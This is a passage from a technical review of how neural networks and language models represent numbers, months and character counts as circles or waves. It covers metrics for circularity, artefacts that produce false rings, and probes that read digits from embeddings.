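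Power shares have their own weakness, since they give higher scores to loops that follow a single smooth wave. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how a language model counts the characters in a line of text, gives a general construction for a closed loop of vectors in which each is similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to those further away. Such a loop needs many frequencies. If each of 59 unit vectors has a dot product of 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with all the others, the strongest frequency accounts for only 7% of the variation. The vectors still form a loop, but no two-dimensional plot will show it well.

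For the character counts themselves, the same work compares the variance explained by a set of Fourier waves with the variance explained by an equal number of principal components, which is the most that any set of that many directions can explain. The Fourier waves fell short of this maximum by at most 10%. This comparison is useful when the power is spread over several frequencies, because it measures how well the waves together describe the curve.

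### Measuring the scatter of individual numbers

A strong periodic signal can hide wide scatter among individual numbers, as it did in the LSTM of Fu and colleagues. Checking each point's distance from the centre helps detect this. The standard deviation of these distances divided by their mean is 0 for a perfect circle and about 23% for an ellipse twice as long as it is wide.

The spread of the radius does not depend on angles. Shuffling the labels on a clock face, or crowding all twelve hours into one quarter of the dial, would not change it. *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory* (2026) proposes two scores that do measure angles, for speech models whose internal vectors move round a loop during a spoken word. One is the R² of a straight-line fit between the angle and the proportion of the word that has elapsed, which is high if the vector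 turns at a steady rate. The other is the percentage of a full turn completed by the end of the word. Even an ideal case falls a little short of 100%, because the recording consists of separate frames. Similarly, the eleven steps from 12 round to 11 on a clock cover 330°, or 92% of a turn.

For a ring of numbers, one would list the numbers in their order around the ring and use each number's position in place of elapsed time. The angle scores should be read together with the radius, because the ellipse with a radius spread of 23% would still have an R² above 0.98.

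Radius scores can also understate how circular an embedding is. In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found that the circles of days, months and years usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures intensity, and more intense vectors lie further from the centre. They suggest the whole structure is better thought of as a cone. Points on a cone would have a large radius spread even if their angles were perfect.

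Another check is the share of the embedding's total variation that lies in the plane of u and v, whatever its frequency. A low share means that most of what distinguishes the numbers lies outside that plane. The ring may still be important, because a network with five equal rings in perpendicular planes can have at most 20% of the variation in each. The more informative figure is the fraction of the variation within the plane that follows the chosen frequency. It is 1 for a clean ring and falls as the points scatter or as other frequencies contribute.

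This fraction needs a baseline because even random vectors can produce a convincing ring. For 59 random embeddings with 128 coordinates each, nearly 70% of the variation in the plane will follow whichever frequency the researcher picks.

### Scores that don't use the order of the numbers

All the Fourier scores require the researcher to know the order of the items in advance. Engels and colleagues wanted to find circles in language models without knowing what to look for, so they asked more generally whether a cloud of points in a plane is one two-dimensional feature or two one-dimensional features plotted together.

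They distinguish two ways a cloud can split. It is separable if some rotation makes the horizontal and vertical positions statistically independent, and their example is latitude and longitude. It is a mixture if it consists of features that never occur together, such as a separate direction for each breed of dog. A circle is neither, since knowing a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, however the circle is rotated.

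Real data rarely satisfy such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turn them into two indices:

- The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so, despite the name, a low index means that the cloud is more separable. They try 1,000 angles and estimate the information at each by sorting the points into a 40-by-40 grid.
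- The mixture index is the largest fraction of points that fit in a thin straight band. The half-width of the band is a tenth of the points' typical distance from its centre line. In tests on artificial data, they judged a cloud with 63.96% of its points in the band to be a likely mixture, and one with 17.84% to be an unlikely one.

Even a perfect ring has a mixture index of about 0.22, well above zero, because a band laid along the rim contains a fair portion of the curve.

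Engels and colleagues applied both indices to GPT-2. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and grouped similar directions into 1,000 clusters. They then ranked the clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. The clusters for days, months and years, which they had already picked out by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. That is a good result for a method that uses no information about calendars, but it depends somewhat on how the two indices are combined. With another formula, the months dropped to 105th, while the days and years ranked 8th and 12th.

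A square outline or a figure of eight would also rank high, so a high rank doesn't identify a circle. A ring of days in scrambled order would score the same as one in the right order. Engels and colleagues are unsure whether the other high-ranking clusters are meaningful features that they failed to interpret. They also note that the definitions are purely statistical, which is why they ran separate interventions to test whether the model uses its circles. The indices suit language models, where the same word in thousands of contexts supplies thousands of points, but they work badly on a small network's embedding table, because 59 points spread over 1,600 grid cells will appear related whether or not they are.

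Persistent homology tests only whether the points form a loop. *On the effectiveness of persistent homology* (2022) describes the usual procedure, which links every two points no more than a distance r apart and fills in each triangle whose corners are all linked. As r gradually increases, the procedure records the values of r at which each loop appears and fills in. The difference between these two values is the loop's lifespan. The longer the lifespan, the more likely the loop is to reflect the shape of the data rather than an accident of spacing.

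On a clock face of radius 1, neighbouring hours are 0.52 apart, so the twelve points link into a loop when the linking distance r reaches 0.52. The loop lasts until r = 1.73, when hours four places apart become linked and triangles cover the centre. The 59 vectors with many frequencies also form a loop, which appears at r = 1 and fills in at r = 1.41, even though their strongest frequency accounts for only 7% of the variation.

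The results are usually given as Betti numbers, which count separate pieces, loops and enclosed voids. A circle has Betti numbers (1, 1, 0) and a filled disc has (1, 0, 0). A torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, has (1, 2, 1) because it is one piece with two independent loops and one enclosed void.

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores to compare networks that add modulo 59. It groups the neurons by frequency and treats each group's response to each of the 3,481 input pairs as one point. The grouping matters because numbers that are neighbours on one frequency's ring may be far apart on another's, so a loop that is obvious within one frequency can disappear when distances combine several frequencies.

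The results of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also show that the method can miss small holes. Some networks appeared to have a filled disc at the output, but every disc they checked by hand was really a ring with a small hole. An example with fewer points shows why. If a ring has an outer radius of 1 and a hole of radius 0.1, the hole fills in at about r = 0.17. But 59 points spread evenly over the ring would be roughly 0.23 apart, so the hole would fill in before the points joined into a loop. Even when the method works, it can't distinguish a circle from an ellipse or any other closed curve, and it ignores the order of the numbers.

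### Which scores to report together

For a small network with a known number order, a sensible minimum is to report each leading frequency's share of the power, its axis ratio, and the fraction of the variation in its plane that follows that frequency. The power share detects noise, the axis ratio detects flattened rings, and the fraction in the plane detects scatter. All three should be reported alongside their values after the numbers are shuffled, since random embeddings can score well on the axis ratio and the fraction in the plane.

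The circularity score is still worth reporting for comparison with Zhong and colleagues, but as four values, each with its frequency, instead of one average. Frequencies such as 35, 35, 8 and 8 with high shares suggest two rings. Four different frequencies would be a sign of the cosine problem, and low shares would be a reason to check for blended rings before calling the network non-circular.

A researcher studying a language model may not know which concepts are cyclic, but can find candidates with the indices of Engels and colleagues or with persistent homology. Once a candidate has a plausible order, the researcher should compute the angle fit and the radius spread on individual examples, not on the average for each number or word.

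## Other causes of circular pictures: the method, the data and smoothness

Numbers can form an almost perfect ring in a plot for reasons that have nothing to do with arithmetic. The projection used to make the plot can produce a ring from random vectors. Training text can produce one if words that are close together in a cycle also tend to appear near each other in sentences. Any sequence of vectors that changes gradually has wave-shaped principal components, even if nothing in it repeats. The usual control, shuffling the numbers, rules out only the first of these causes.

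### Rings made from random vectors

Take p random vectors with d coordinates each, all independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and label the vectors 0 to p − 1. Pick a frequency k, write θₙ for the angle 2πkn/p, and compute the direction u as for any embedding. Since u is a sum over all the vectors, the dot product that sets the horizontal position of the number n has two parts:

E(n)·u = |E(n)|² cos θₙ + Σ cos θₘ E(m)·E(n),

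where the sum runs over every number m except n. The squared length |E(n)|² is close to d, so the first part is close to d cos θₙ, which is what a perfect circle requires. The dot products in the sum are random with variance d, and the squared cosines add up to about p/2, so the sum has a standard deviation of about √(dp/2). Dividing this by d gives the noise relative to the radius:

noise / radius ≈ √(p/2d).

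The same holds for the vertical position. The ring appears because each vector is one of the terms in u and v, and in high dimensions a vector's dot product with itself is much larger than its dot products with the others.

For p = 100 numbers and d = 4,096 coordinates, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, the noise is 11% of the radius, so a plot shows a clear ring with the numbers in the right order. With 59 numbers and 128 coordinates, the noise is 48% and the ring is ragged. Short lists give the clearest rings. For example, twelve random vectors with 4,096 coordinates form a ring with only 4% noise.

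Checking the share of variance usually reveals such a ring. Its squared radius is about 2d/p, while each vector has a squared length of about d, so the plane holds only about 2/p of the variance. For 100 numbers that is 2%, whereas each ring in an embedding made of four equal rings would hold 25%. The check is much weaker for short lists. Seven random vectors span six dimensions once their average is subtracted, and each of the three possible frequencies holds about a third of the variance. A ring of weekdays that holds a third of the variance is therefore no stronger than chance would produce.

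Shuffling the numbers many times gives a more exact comparison. For any vectors, each frequency then accounts on average for 2/(p − 1) of the variance around the mean (period 2, which has no sine wave, accounts for half as much). If a researcher chose the strongest of many frequencies for the real order, the comparison is fair only if they also choose the strongest in every shuffle. Short lists are a problem here too, because seven weekdays fit round a ring in only 360 different orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same. The true order therefore has at least a 1 in 360 chance of coming out best by luck.

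Leaving each number out of its own projection removes the artefact altogether. One computes u and v from the other p − 1 embeddings and then plots the missing one. This removes the term |E(n)|² cos θₙ, so a random vector lands near the centre, while a member of a real ring still lands in its place. Unless one first subtracts the average of the other embeddings, any offset that all the embeddings share produces a false ring, turned by 180°, because the remaining cosines no longer add up to zero.

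### Linear maps that draw any shape

Fitting a map to the circle, as a probe does, makes the problem worse. Suppose the p embeddings are linearly independent, which requires d to be at least p. Let Y be any table of p points in the plane. Then the matrix

W = Eᵀ(EEᵀ)⁻¹Y

sends every embedding exactly to its point, since EW = Y. The points in Y could form a circle, a spiral or the outline of France. Random vectors are almost certain to be independent if d is at least p, so a perfect fit on the numbers used for fitting is no evidence of a circle.

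Testing the map on a number left out of the fit reveals whether the fitting created the circle. If the map was fitted to place 100 random vectors with 4,096 coordinates on a circle of radius 1, another random vector will typically land only 0.11 from the centre along each axis.

Karkada and colleagues found the same effect with word embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020. They trained linear probes to predict the year from 60 of the embeddings and tested them on 60 others. As they gave the probes more principal components, the error on the training years fell, reaching zero when there were as many components as training years. At that point the error on the other years peaked.

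Testing a probe on a language model takes extra care because the same number occurs in many prompts. The probe can memorise the position of 37 from some prompts and predict it correctly in new ones. To test for a circle, a researcher has to hold out every prompt that contains 37.

### Similarity that depends on distance round a cycle

Principal components and Fourier waves agree exactly if the dot product of two embeddings depends only on s, the number of steps between them round a cycle. Write this dot product as g(s). The distance is the same in both directions, so g(s) = g(−s). The entry in row m and column n of the Gram matrix is then g(m − n), and such a matrix is called circulant.

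Principal components of centred data come from the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix, which are the patterns that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. A cosine wave is one of them. Multiplying row m by the wave and replacing n with m − s gives

Σ g(m − n) cos(2πkn/p) = Σ g(s) cos(2πk(m − s)/p)

= cos(2πkm/p) Σ g(s) cos(2πks/p) + sin(2πkm/p) Σ g(s) sin(2πks/p).

The last sum is zero because the terms for s and −s cancel. That leaves the original wave multiplied by

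λₖ = Σ g(s) cos(2πks/p).

The same steps with a sine wave give the same λₖ. The two waves therefore have equal variance, and plotting one against the other gives a circle of radius √(2λₖ/p).

For example, suppose the dot product of a month with itself is 6, and the dot product of two different months is lower by 1 for each month between them, reaching 0 for months half a year apart. Then λ₁ is 14.9, λ₃ is 2, λ₅ is 1.1, and λ₂, λ₄ and λ₆ are 0. The circle at k = 1 holds 83% of the variance around the mean and shows the months in calendar order, although the table of similarities contains no angles or sums.

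Physicists know the same result from regular lattices. For systems that look the same from every site, *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) relates the principal components to the lattice's natural waves, and the components' variances to a Fourier transform of the data.

Karkada and colleagues argue that ordinary text produces this kind of similarity. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec learn only from how often words occur near each other. The dot product of the embeddings of words i and j approximates log(P(i,j)/(P(i)P(j))), which is positive if the words appear together more often than by chance. If this value for two months depends only on the interval between them, the table of values for all the months is circulant and their embeddings must form a circle.

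They tested this on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, counting words that occurred within 16 places of each other. The values for months depended mainly on the interval between them and fell roughly exponentially as it grew. For such a decay, the theory predicts that the slowest wave forms the largest circle and that faster waves form smaller ones. The word embeddings matched this prediction, as did the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They left out "May" when computing the principal components of the word embeddings because it is also a verb. They didn't need to do this for Gemma because the prompts made the meaning clear.

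Years don't form a cycle, so the predicted curve for them is an open loop with frequencies that aren't whole numbers. The embeddings of the years from 1700 to 2020 follow this curve, with kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute the kinks to the large number of Wikipedia articles about the wars.

Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences of two months from the table, but the months still formed a circle, in the right order, in embeddings with 1,000 coordinates. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. So a circle that remains after its most obvious source in the data is deleted may still come from the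 data.

The theory has gaps. Its main version assumes that the co-occurrence matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but the matrix built from Wikipedia has about as many negative as positive ones. As a result, the predicted curves usually have the wrong overall size, though their relative sizes and frequencies are correct. The proofs also cover only word embeddings. The evidence that the theory applies to Gemma is that Gemma's curves look like the predicted ones.

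Still, the result gives researchers a baseline. If a ring of months in a language model also appears in embeddings built from word counts, the ring is not evidence that the model calculates with months. The way a model splits up text can also make its vectors similar. Gemma reads numbers digit by digit, and Karkada and colleagues found that it represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 with similar vectors.

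As a control, Fu and colleagues replaced every whole number in the training text with one drawn at random, keeping only how often each number occurs overall, and trained a transformer on the result. Its embeddings still had the usual spikes, as the raw counts do, but linear probes could no longer recover the remainders. The spikes therefore don't require any connection between a number and the words or numbers around it.

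### Gradual change without a period

Wave-shaped components don't require a cycle, as the open loop of years shows. They also appear in a random walk, in which each vector equals the previous one plus a random step, so they don't require the steady decline in similarity found in Karkada's model.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the components of a walk of n steps when the number of dimensions is much larger than n. Apart from conditions at the two ends, each component v(t) has to satisfy

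2v(t) − v(t − 1) − v(t + 1) = v(t)/λ,

where λ is its variance. A cosine wave does so, because cos(a(t − 1)) + cos(a(t + 1)) equals 2 cos a cos(at). Its variance is λ = 1/(2 − 2 cos a), which is largest for the slowest waves. The ends of the walk permit only waves that complete a whole number of half-cycles, so the kth component is cos(πkt/n). Its share of the variance in a long walk is 6/(π²k²), or 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third.

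Plotting the first component against the second amounts to plotting cos θ against cos 2θ, which gives an arc of a parabola. Statisticians call this the arch or horseshoe effect. Plotting the second component against the third gives a fish-shaped loop whose two ends cross, which a reader could mistake for a rough circle. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and their plots matched these curves closely.

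The loops that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 also tend to appear in the second and third components. Years do not repeat in a cycle, so gradual change may be enough to explain their loop.

Neuroscientists face the same problem in recordings of brain activity. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that signals that vary smoothly, or that contain the same brief event at shifted times, produce oscillating principal components even if nothing in the signals oscillates. Dyer and Kording discuss this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023). They warn against inferring the components' origin from their shape, because very different datasets can have nearly the same components.

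*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the effect of shifted events with a simple calculation. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bump z(t), but neuron i is early by a small time τᵢ. Its response is then approximately

z(t + τᵢ) ≈ z(t) + τᵢ z′(t).

The slope z′(t) of a bump is positive on one side and negative on the other. Principal component analysis therefore finds the bump, then something like its slope, then something like the slope of the slope. These components look like waves of increasing frequency. Features that each respond to a different range of numbers could produce the same pattern, with the number in place of time.

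This has misled interpretability researchers. *The purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, plots random walks in 5 to 500 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grows, the path along the leading components looks more deliberate. Its writer recalls seeing similar curves while working on modular addition and mistaking them for signs of a hidden bias in a sampling procedure. Others had plotted a network's activations layer by layer and interpreted the resulting arch as two behaviours, one that grows with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers.

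Artificial sequences that have no period but change as gradually as the real one are a better comparison than shuffled data. A commenter on the post suggests comparing the variances of the components with those of permuted data, but this wouldn't catch the problem. Reordering whole vectors leaves the variances unchanged, and shuffling each coordinate separately destroys the gradual change, so a pure random walk would appear to have significant structure. Shuffling the numbers before a Fourier projection has the same defect.

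The plot can also help distinguish a circular representation from an ordinary sequence. The first two principal components of a random walk have different frequencies, and their variances differ by a factor of four, so they can't trace a circle. The two ends of an ordinary sequence also lie far apart along the first component, whereas in a circle of months, December should be next to January.

These checks fail if the random walk must end where it started. Its Gram matrix is then circulant, its components come in pairs with equal variance, and the first pair traces a full circle and accounts for 61% of the variance. So for a cyclic list such as the months, a circle may mean only that neighbouring items have similar vectors.

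Repetition is much harder to explain by gradual change. Over the numbers 0 to 999, a wave of period 10 repeats 100 times, and it would account for about 0.0015% of the variance in a random walk. Gradual change might still explain slower waves, including the wave of period 100 in the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J.

### The rippled curve of character counts

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* offers a different explanation for waves of this kind. Anthropic researchers studied how their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. For each character count from 1 to 150, they averaged the model's internal vectors after an early layer. These averages form a twisting curve. Its first six principal components capture 95% of the variance, and in the first three it resembles a helix.

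*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* attributes the ripples to a compromise. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use too many dimensions, but putting them all on a straight line would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. A curve that winds through a few dimensions still keeps distant counts distinct.

The compromise produces ripples because a few waves can't cancel at every nonzero distance. Suppose twelve vectors in a cycle should each resemble only themselves, but only six dimensions are available. Using the three slowest frequencies with equal strength gives dot products of 3, 1.4, −1, −1, 0, −0.4 and −1 at distances of 0 to 6 steps. The similarity falls below zero, rises again and then falls again. The Anthropic researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained a separate probe for each count. Each probe responded most strongly near its own count,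 but also had a fainter band of response on either side.

The variances alone aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from mere smoothness, because the first six components of a random walk hold 91% of its variance, close to the 95% for the character counts. Experiments that changed the vectors give stronger evidence. Deleting the leading components of the curve at one early layer made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. In another test, the researchers took a line of 42 characters and replaced its position on the curve with the average position for a different count. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

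Those tests show that the model uses the curve, but not that the ripples exist because they save dimensions. The curvature has a clearer purpose in a later step of the calculation, where attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, at a certain offset, with a similar curve for the line width. The dot product is then large when the number of characters left is in a particular range. This wouldn't work on a straight line through the origin, because the dot product of two positions would grow with both of them.

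### Circles that training favours

Projecting random vectors can produce a ring that reflects the method rather than the network. Rings that come from similarity or gradual change are real arrangements of the vectors, and later layers can use them. For example, the general shape of Claude's curve may come from smoothness, but the model may still use the curve to count characters.

Small networks trained only on modular addition have no text to learn from, so their rings must come from the task and the training, not from word statistics. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) compare a ring with the arrangement that separates the answers best, in which the output vectors, one per class, are all equally far apart. Classifiers tend to settle on this arrangement, a tendency called neural collapse. With K classes it takes K − 1 dimensions, so sums modulo 97 need 96, while a ring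 needs two.

Tan and colleagues compare the training loss of the two arrangements. With output vectors of length 1, the ring has a higher prediction error, by about 0.24 in cross-entropy loss, but a smaller weight-decay penalty. In a network where two layers multiply together, weight decay in effect penalises the sum of the output matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix uses each direction. This sum is √(2K) = 13.9 for the ring and √(K(K − 1)) = 96.5 for the equally spaced vectors. The ring therefore has the lower total loss once the weight-decay coefficient exceeds 0.24/82.6, or about 0.003. For larger K, the difference in cross-entropy loss stays nearly constant while the difference between the sums grows in proportion to K.

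They also explain how the ring could reach the embeddings. The output matrix receives strong gradients from every example and settles into a plane first. The embeddings' gradients then lie in a corresponding plane, and weight decay shrinks the parts of the embeddings outside it. Within the plane, equal spacing minimises the loss, and the pattern of correct answers forces the embeddings to follow a single frequency.

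This is a good reason to expect few dimensions, but a weaker reason to expect exactly two. The calculation compares one ring with one rival and leaves out embeddings with several rings, which trained networks usually have. The account of the embeddings also assumes that the output matrix has already settled into two dimensions. The numerical example describes a very uncertain network. With vectors of length 1 and the scale Tan and colleagues use, the ring gives the right answer a probability of only 2.2%, against 2.8% for the equally spaced vectors. Neighbouring answers on a ring of 97 are 3.7° apart, so a confident network would need much longer vectors, but the comparison holds their length fixed. Adding rings of other frequencies would separate neighbours with less added length.

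Morwani and colleagues had already made a theoretical case for many frequencies in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* (2023). The margin is the gap between the logit of the right answer and the highest logit among the wrong ones. For networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input, they proved that the largest margin for a given size of weights requires each neuron to follow a single wave and the neurons together to use all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. The neurons in the network of He, Wang and colleagues also used every frequency between them. The theorem explains why such networks learn waves, but it predicts that they use every frequency, whereas Tan and colleagues predict only one.

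Researchers can also impose circles on purpose. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) added a small set of weights to Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" They trained these weights to move the model's internal vectors towards perfect circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 for the month's number and the offset. The training never used the model's answers. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about the same as the 71.9% from training on the correct answers. Training on the correct answers also made the model's circles for the sum cleaner at periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but barely changed them at other periods.

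The cleaner circles alone did not account for the better arithmetic. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, and copying a random set of directions of the same size did no better. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. Training towards the circles had evidently also changed something else that the original model needed to answer correctly.

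## Reading remainders from embeddings with probes

A Fourier spectrum describes the vectors for all the numbers together, while a probe tests whether a digit can be read from a single vector, such as the final 4 from the vector for 374. Researchers train the probe on the vectors of some numbers and test it on others. Probes can read digits very accurately from many language models. They have also failed on embeddings with strong periodic power, so a strong spectrum doesn't guarantee that a probe will succeed.

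### Three ways to turn a vector into a digit

A linear probe for the remainder after division by T computes T scores from a vector x, one for each remainder. The score for remainder r is w·x + b, with a separate w and b learned for each r. The probe picks the remainder with the highest score. This procedure does not use the order of the remainders, such as the fact that 3 comes between 2 and 4.

A circular probe has only two outputs. For digits in base b, training adjusts a matrix P with two rows so that Px comes as close as possible to

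(cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)),

where t is the correct digit. The angle of Px then gives the digit. Suppose the probe for the last digit of 374 outputs (−0.75, 0.60), which is at an angle of 141°. In base 10 the digits are 36° apart, and 141/36 = 3.9, which rounds to 4.

A sinusoidal probe reads the whole number at once. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for input embeddings, where each number has exactly one vector. An ordinary 1,000-class classifier doesn't work there because it can't learn weights for a number missing from its training set. The sinusoidal probe builds every number's weights from the same sine and cosine waves, so training on other numbers also determines the weights for 374.

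For example, suppose the probe extracts cos(36°n) and sin(36°n) from the vector of n. It can then give each candidate m the score

cos(36°n) cos(36°m) + sin(36°n) sin(36°m) = cos(36°(n − m)),

which is highest for every m with the same last digit as n. Scores from waves of longer periods single out one of these candidates. In a later version of the probe, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, give each extracted value a single wave and let training choose its frequency, amplitude and phase.

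### Digits in Llama 3 and Mistral

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with the mistakes Llama 3 8B makes when it adds seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, such as 823 instead of 833. Levy and Geva argue that a model that stored numbers as positions on a line would be off by small amounts instead. The mistakes suggest that Llama stores numbers as digits, but a model that calculated its answer digit by digit could make the same mistakes however it stored the inputs.

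They used probes to test directly how the models store numbers. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each number up to 2,000 as the whole prompt and took the vector at the last token in every layer. They trained a circular probe for each digit place on 1,800 of the numbers and tested it on the other 200. The table gives the percentage of numbers for which the probes got every digit right, averaged over layers 3 and up.

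| Base | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 1000 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16 | 67 | 7 | 91 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 13 | 72 | 8 | 92 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

Only the 200 unseen numbers count as evidence, since a linear map could fit any targets for the 1,800 training numbers. Bases 9 and 11 are the best controls because they need as many digits as base 10 and almost the same precision in the angle. Base 5 does well because a number's last k digits in base 5 depend only on its last k decimal digits.

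The probe's failure in base 2000 is weak evidence against a circular representation. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are 0.18° apart, so an error of 0.1° produces a wrong answer. The vectors could follow the circle closely enough to show a number's approximate size, and the probe could still score zero.

Accuracy was low before layer 3, as one would expect if the model needs a few layers to combine the tokens of a longer number. The probes got all 200 numbers right in Mistral's best layer. Levy and Geva also tested the Llama probes on the words "zero" to "fifty", which were not in the training data. The probes reached 68.6% accuracy at layer 14, so they can't have merely memorised numerals.

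Their plots are weaker evidence. In layer 2 of Llama, the first two principal components place the numbers in order along two half-circles, which Levy and Geva take as a hint that the digits are represented circularly. But any sequence of vectors that changes gradually produces such an arch.

### One probe for the whole number

Kadlčík and colleagues tested their sinusoidal probe on the input embeddings of models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. They divided the numbers 0 to 999 into 20 groups and tested each group with a probe trained on the other 19. The probe chose among all 1,000 numbers and was nearly perfect on most models. It beat probes based on linear, logarithmic or binary encodings. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on the real embeddings in shuffled order.

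The one clear exception was OLMo 2 32B. Its embeddings showed little of the usual wave pattern and the sinusoidal probe did badly on them, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. It can evidently add accurately without a number format that this probe can read.

Štefánik and colleagues probed the internal layers of six models rather than their input embeddings, and used numbers in recipes, medical records, legal dates and word problems rather than bare numerals. They tested the probes on numbers that never appeared in training. Both versions of the sinusoidal probe exceeded 80% accuracy in nearly every case and 90% in most. The weakest results were mainly in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on realistic text also worked on bare arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts worked poorly on ordinary sentences.

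A probe trained on every layer but one could usually read the numbers in the missing layer too. Štefánik and colleagues infer that the models use the same representation throughout their computation. But they attribute most of this consistency to the residual stream, which carries a vector forward until some layer overwrites it, so a number may stay readable for twenty layers because none of them has changed it.

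The word "universal" in their title is also slightly overstated. They report that different models agree perfectly on the 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings, but they chose 63 because it was the largest cut-off with perfect agreement. They also left out models above 30 billion parameters for lack of hardware, so they didn't return to OLMo 2 32B.

The researchers tried the same method on days and months, leaving out one item at a time. The newer probe identified six of the seven days and 11 of the 12 months in every model. It always missed the first item on the list, even after they reversed the order, and they suspect that the probe's formula fails at zero. The probe learns its own frequencies and doesn't have to make exactly one turn per week, so its success doesn't establish that Sunday lies next to Monday.

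### Periodic power without readable remainders

Strong periodic power in an embedding doesn't guarantee that a probe will work. Fu and colleagues proved this by comparing the average embeddings of the residue classes. Suppose T divides N, and write μᵣ for the average embedding of the numbers with remainder r and μ for the average of all N embeddings. The harmonic power Φ is the total Fourier power at period T and its harmonics T/2, T/3 and so on. (Fu and colleagues divide each power by N and count the frequencies k and N − k separately.) It depends only on how far apart the class averages are:

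Φ = (N/T) Σ |μᵣ − μ|².

Their theorem has two parts:

- If Φ = 0, no linear probe can read the remainder better than chance.
- However large Φ is, there are embeddings with at least that much harmonic power from which no linear probe can do more than slightly better than chance.

Harmonic power is thus not sufficient for reading remainders, but it is necessary for the probes that researchers actually train. When all the class averages coincide, fitting by logistic regression or least squares gives every remainder the same score. A rule chosen another way can still beat chance without harmonic power. Suppose the embeddings of 0, 2 and 4 are the single coordinates −1, −1 and 2, while 1, 3 and 5 all sit at 0. Both averages are 0, so there is no harmonic power at T = 2, but a rule that labels everything below −0.5 even and everything else odd is right for five of the six numbers.

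For the second part, Fu and colleagues give each number a single coordinate. They write n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T numbers below n, and set

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

With N = 100, T = 10 and A = 1, r is the last digit and m is the tens digit. The average over the ten numbers ending in r is r + 4.5B. Changing B moves all ten averages by the same amount, so their variance is always 8.25, the variance of the digits 0 to 9. The harmonic power is therefore 100 × 8.25 = 825 for every B.

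At B = 0.01, the numbers ending in 3 lie between 3 and 3.09, and those ending in 4 lie between 4 and 4.09, so nine cuts separate all ten last digits. At B = 100, the numbers 0 to 9 lie at 0 to 9, the numbers 10 to 19 lie at 100 to 109, and so on, so the last digits run through 0 to 9 ten times along the line. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten stretches, one per digit, so it can label at most 19 of the 100 numbers correctly. It can reach 19, for instance, by labelling 0 to 90 as ending in 0 and giving each number from 91 to 99 its correct label. With 1,000 numbers, the best possible accuracy falls to 10.9%.

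Whether a probe can read the remainder depends on the distance between the class averages relative to the scatter within each class. The Fisher discriminant is this ratio, measured in variances, along the direction where it is largest. In the example it equals 1/B², which is 10,000 at B = 0.01 and 0.0001 at B = 100. It can't be computed from a power spectrum, which sums power over all the coordinates and so loses the direction of the scatter.

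Harmonic power is also different from a visible spike. At B = 10 the embedding is e(n) = n, an ordinary number line, which has a harmonic power of 825 but no spike. At B = 100 the spectrum dips at period 10, where the power is 262, compared with more than 20,000 at the frequencies on either side. Fu and colleagues plot a milder case, with 1,000 numbers, A = 5 and B = 31, that does have both a spike and unreadable digits. The power at period 10 is about two and a half times the power at the neighbouring frequencies, while they put the best linear accuracy at about 11%.

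### Networks trained on the same text

Fu and colleagues found the same mismatch in trained networks. They trained several designs of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, with a single token for each number from 0 to 999. They then trained linear probes on the embeddings and scored them with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

κ = 100 × (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

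Chance gives 0 and a perfect probe gives 100. All the embeddings in the table have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

| Embedding | κ for the last digit (T = 10) |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design | 78 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 39 |
| word2vec | 29 |
| LSTM | about 0 |
| Frequency of each number in the text | about 0 |

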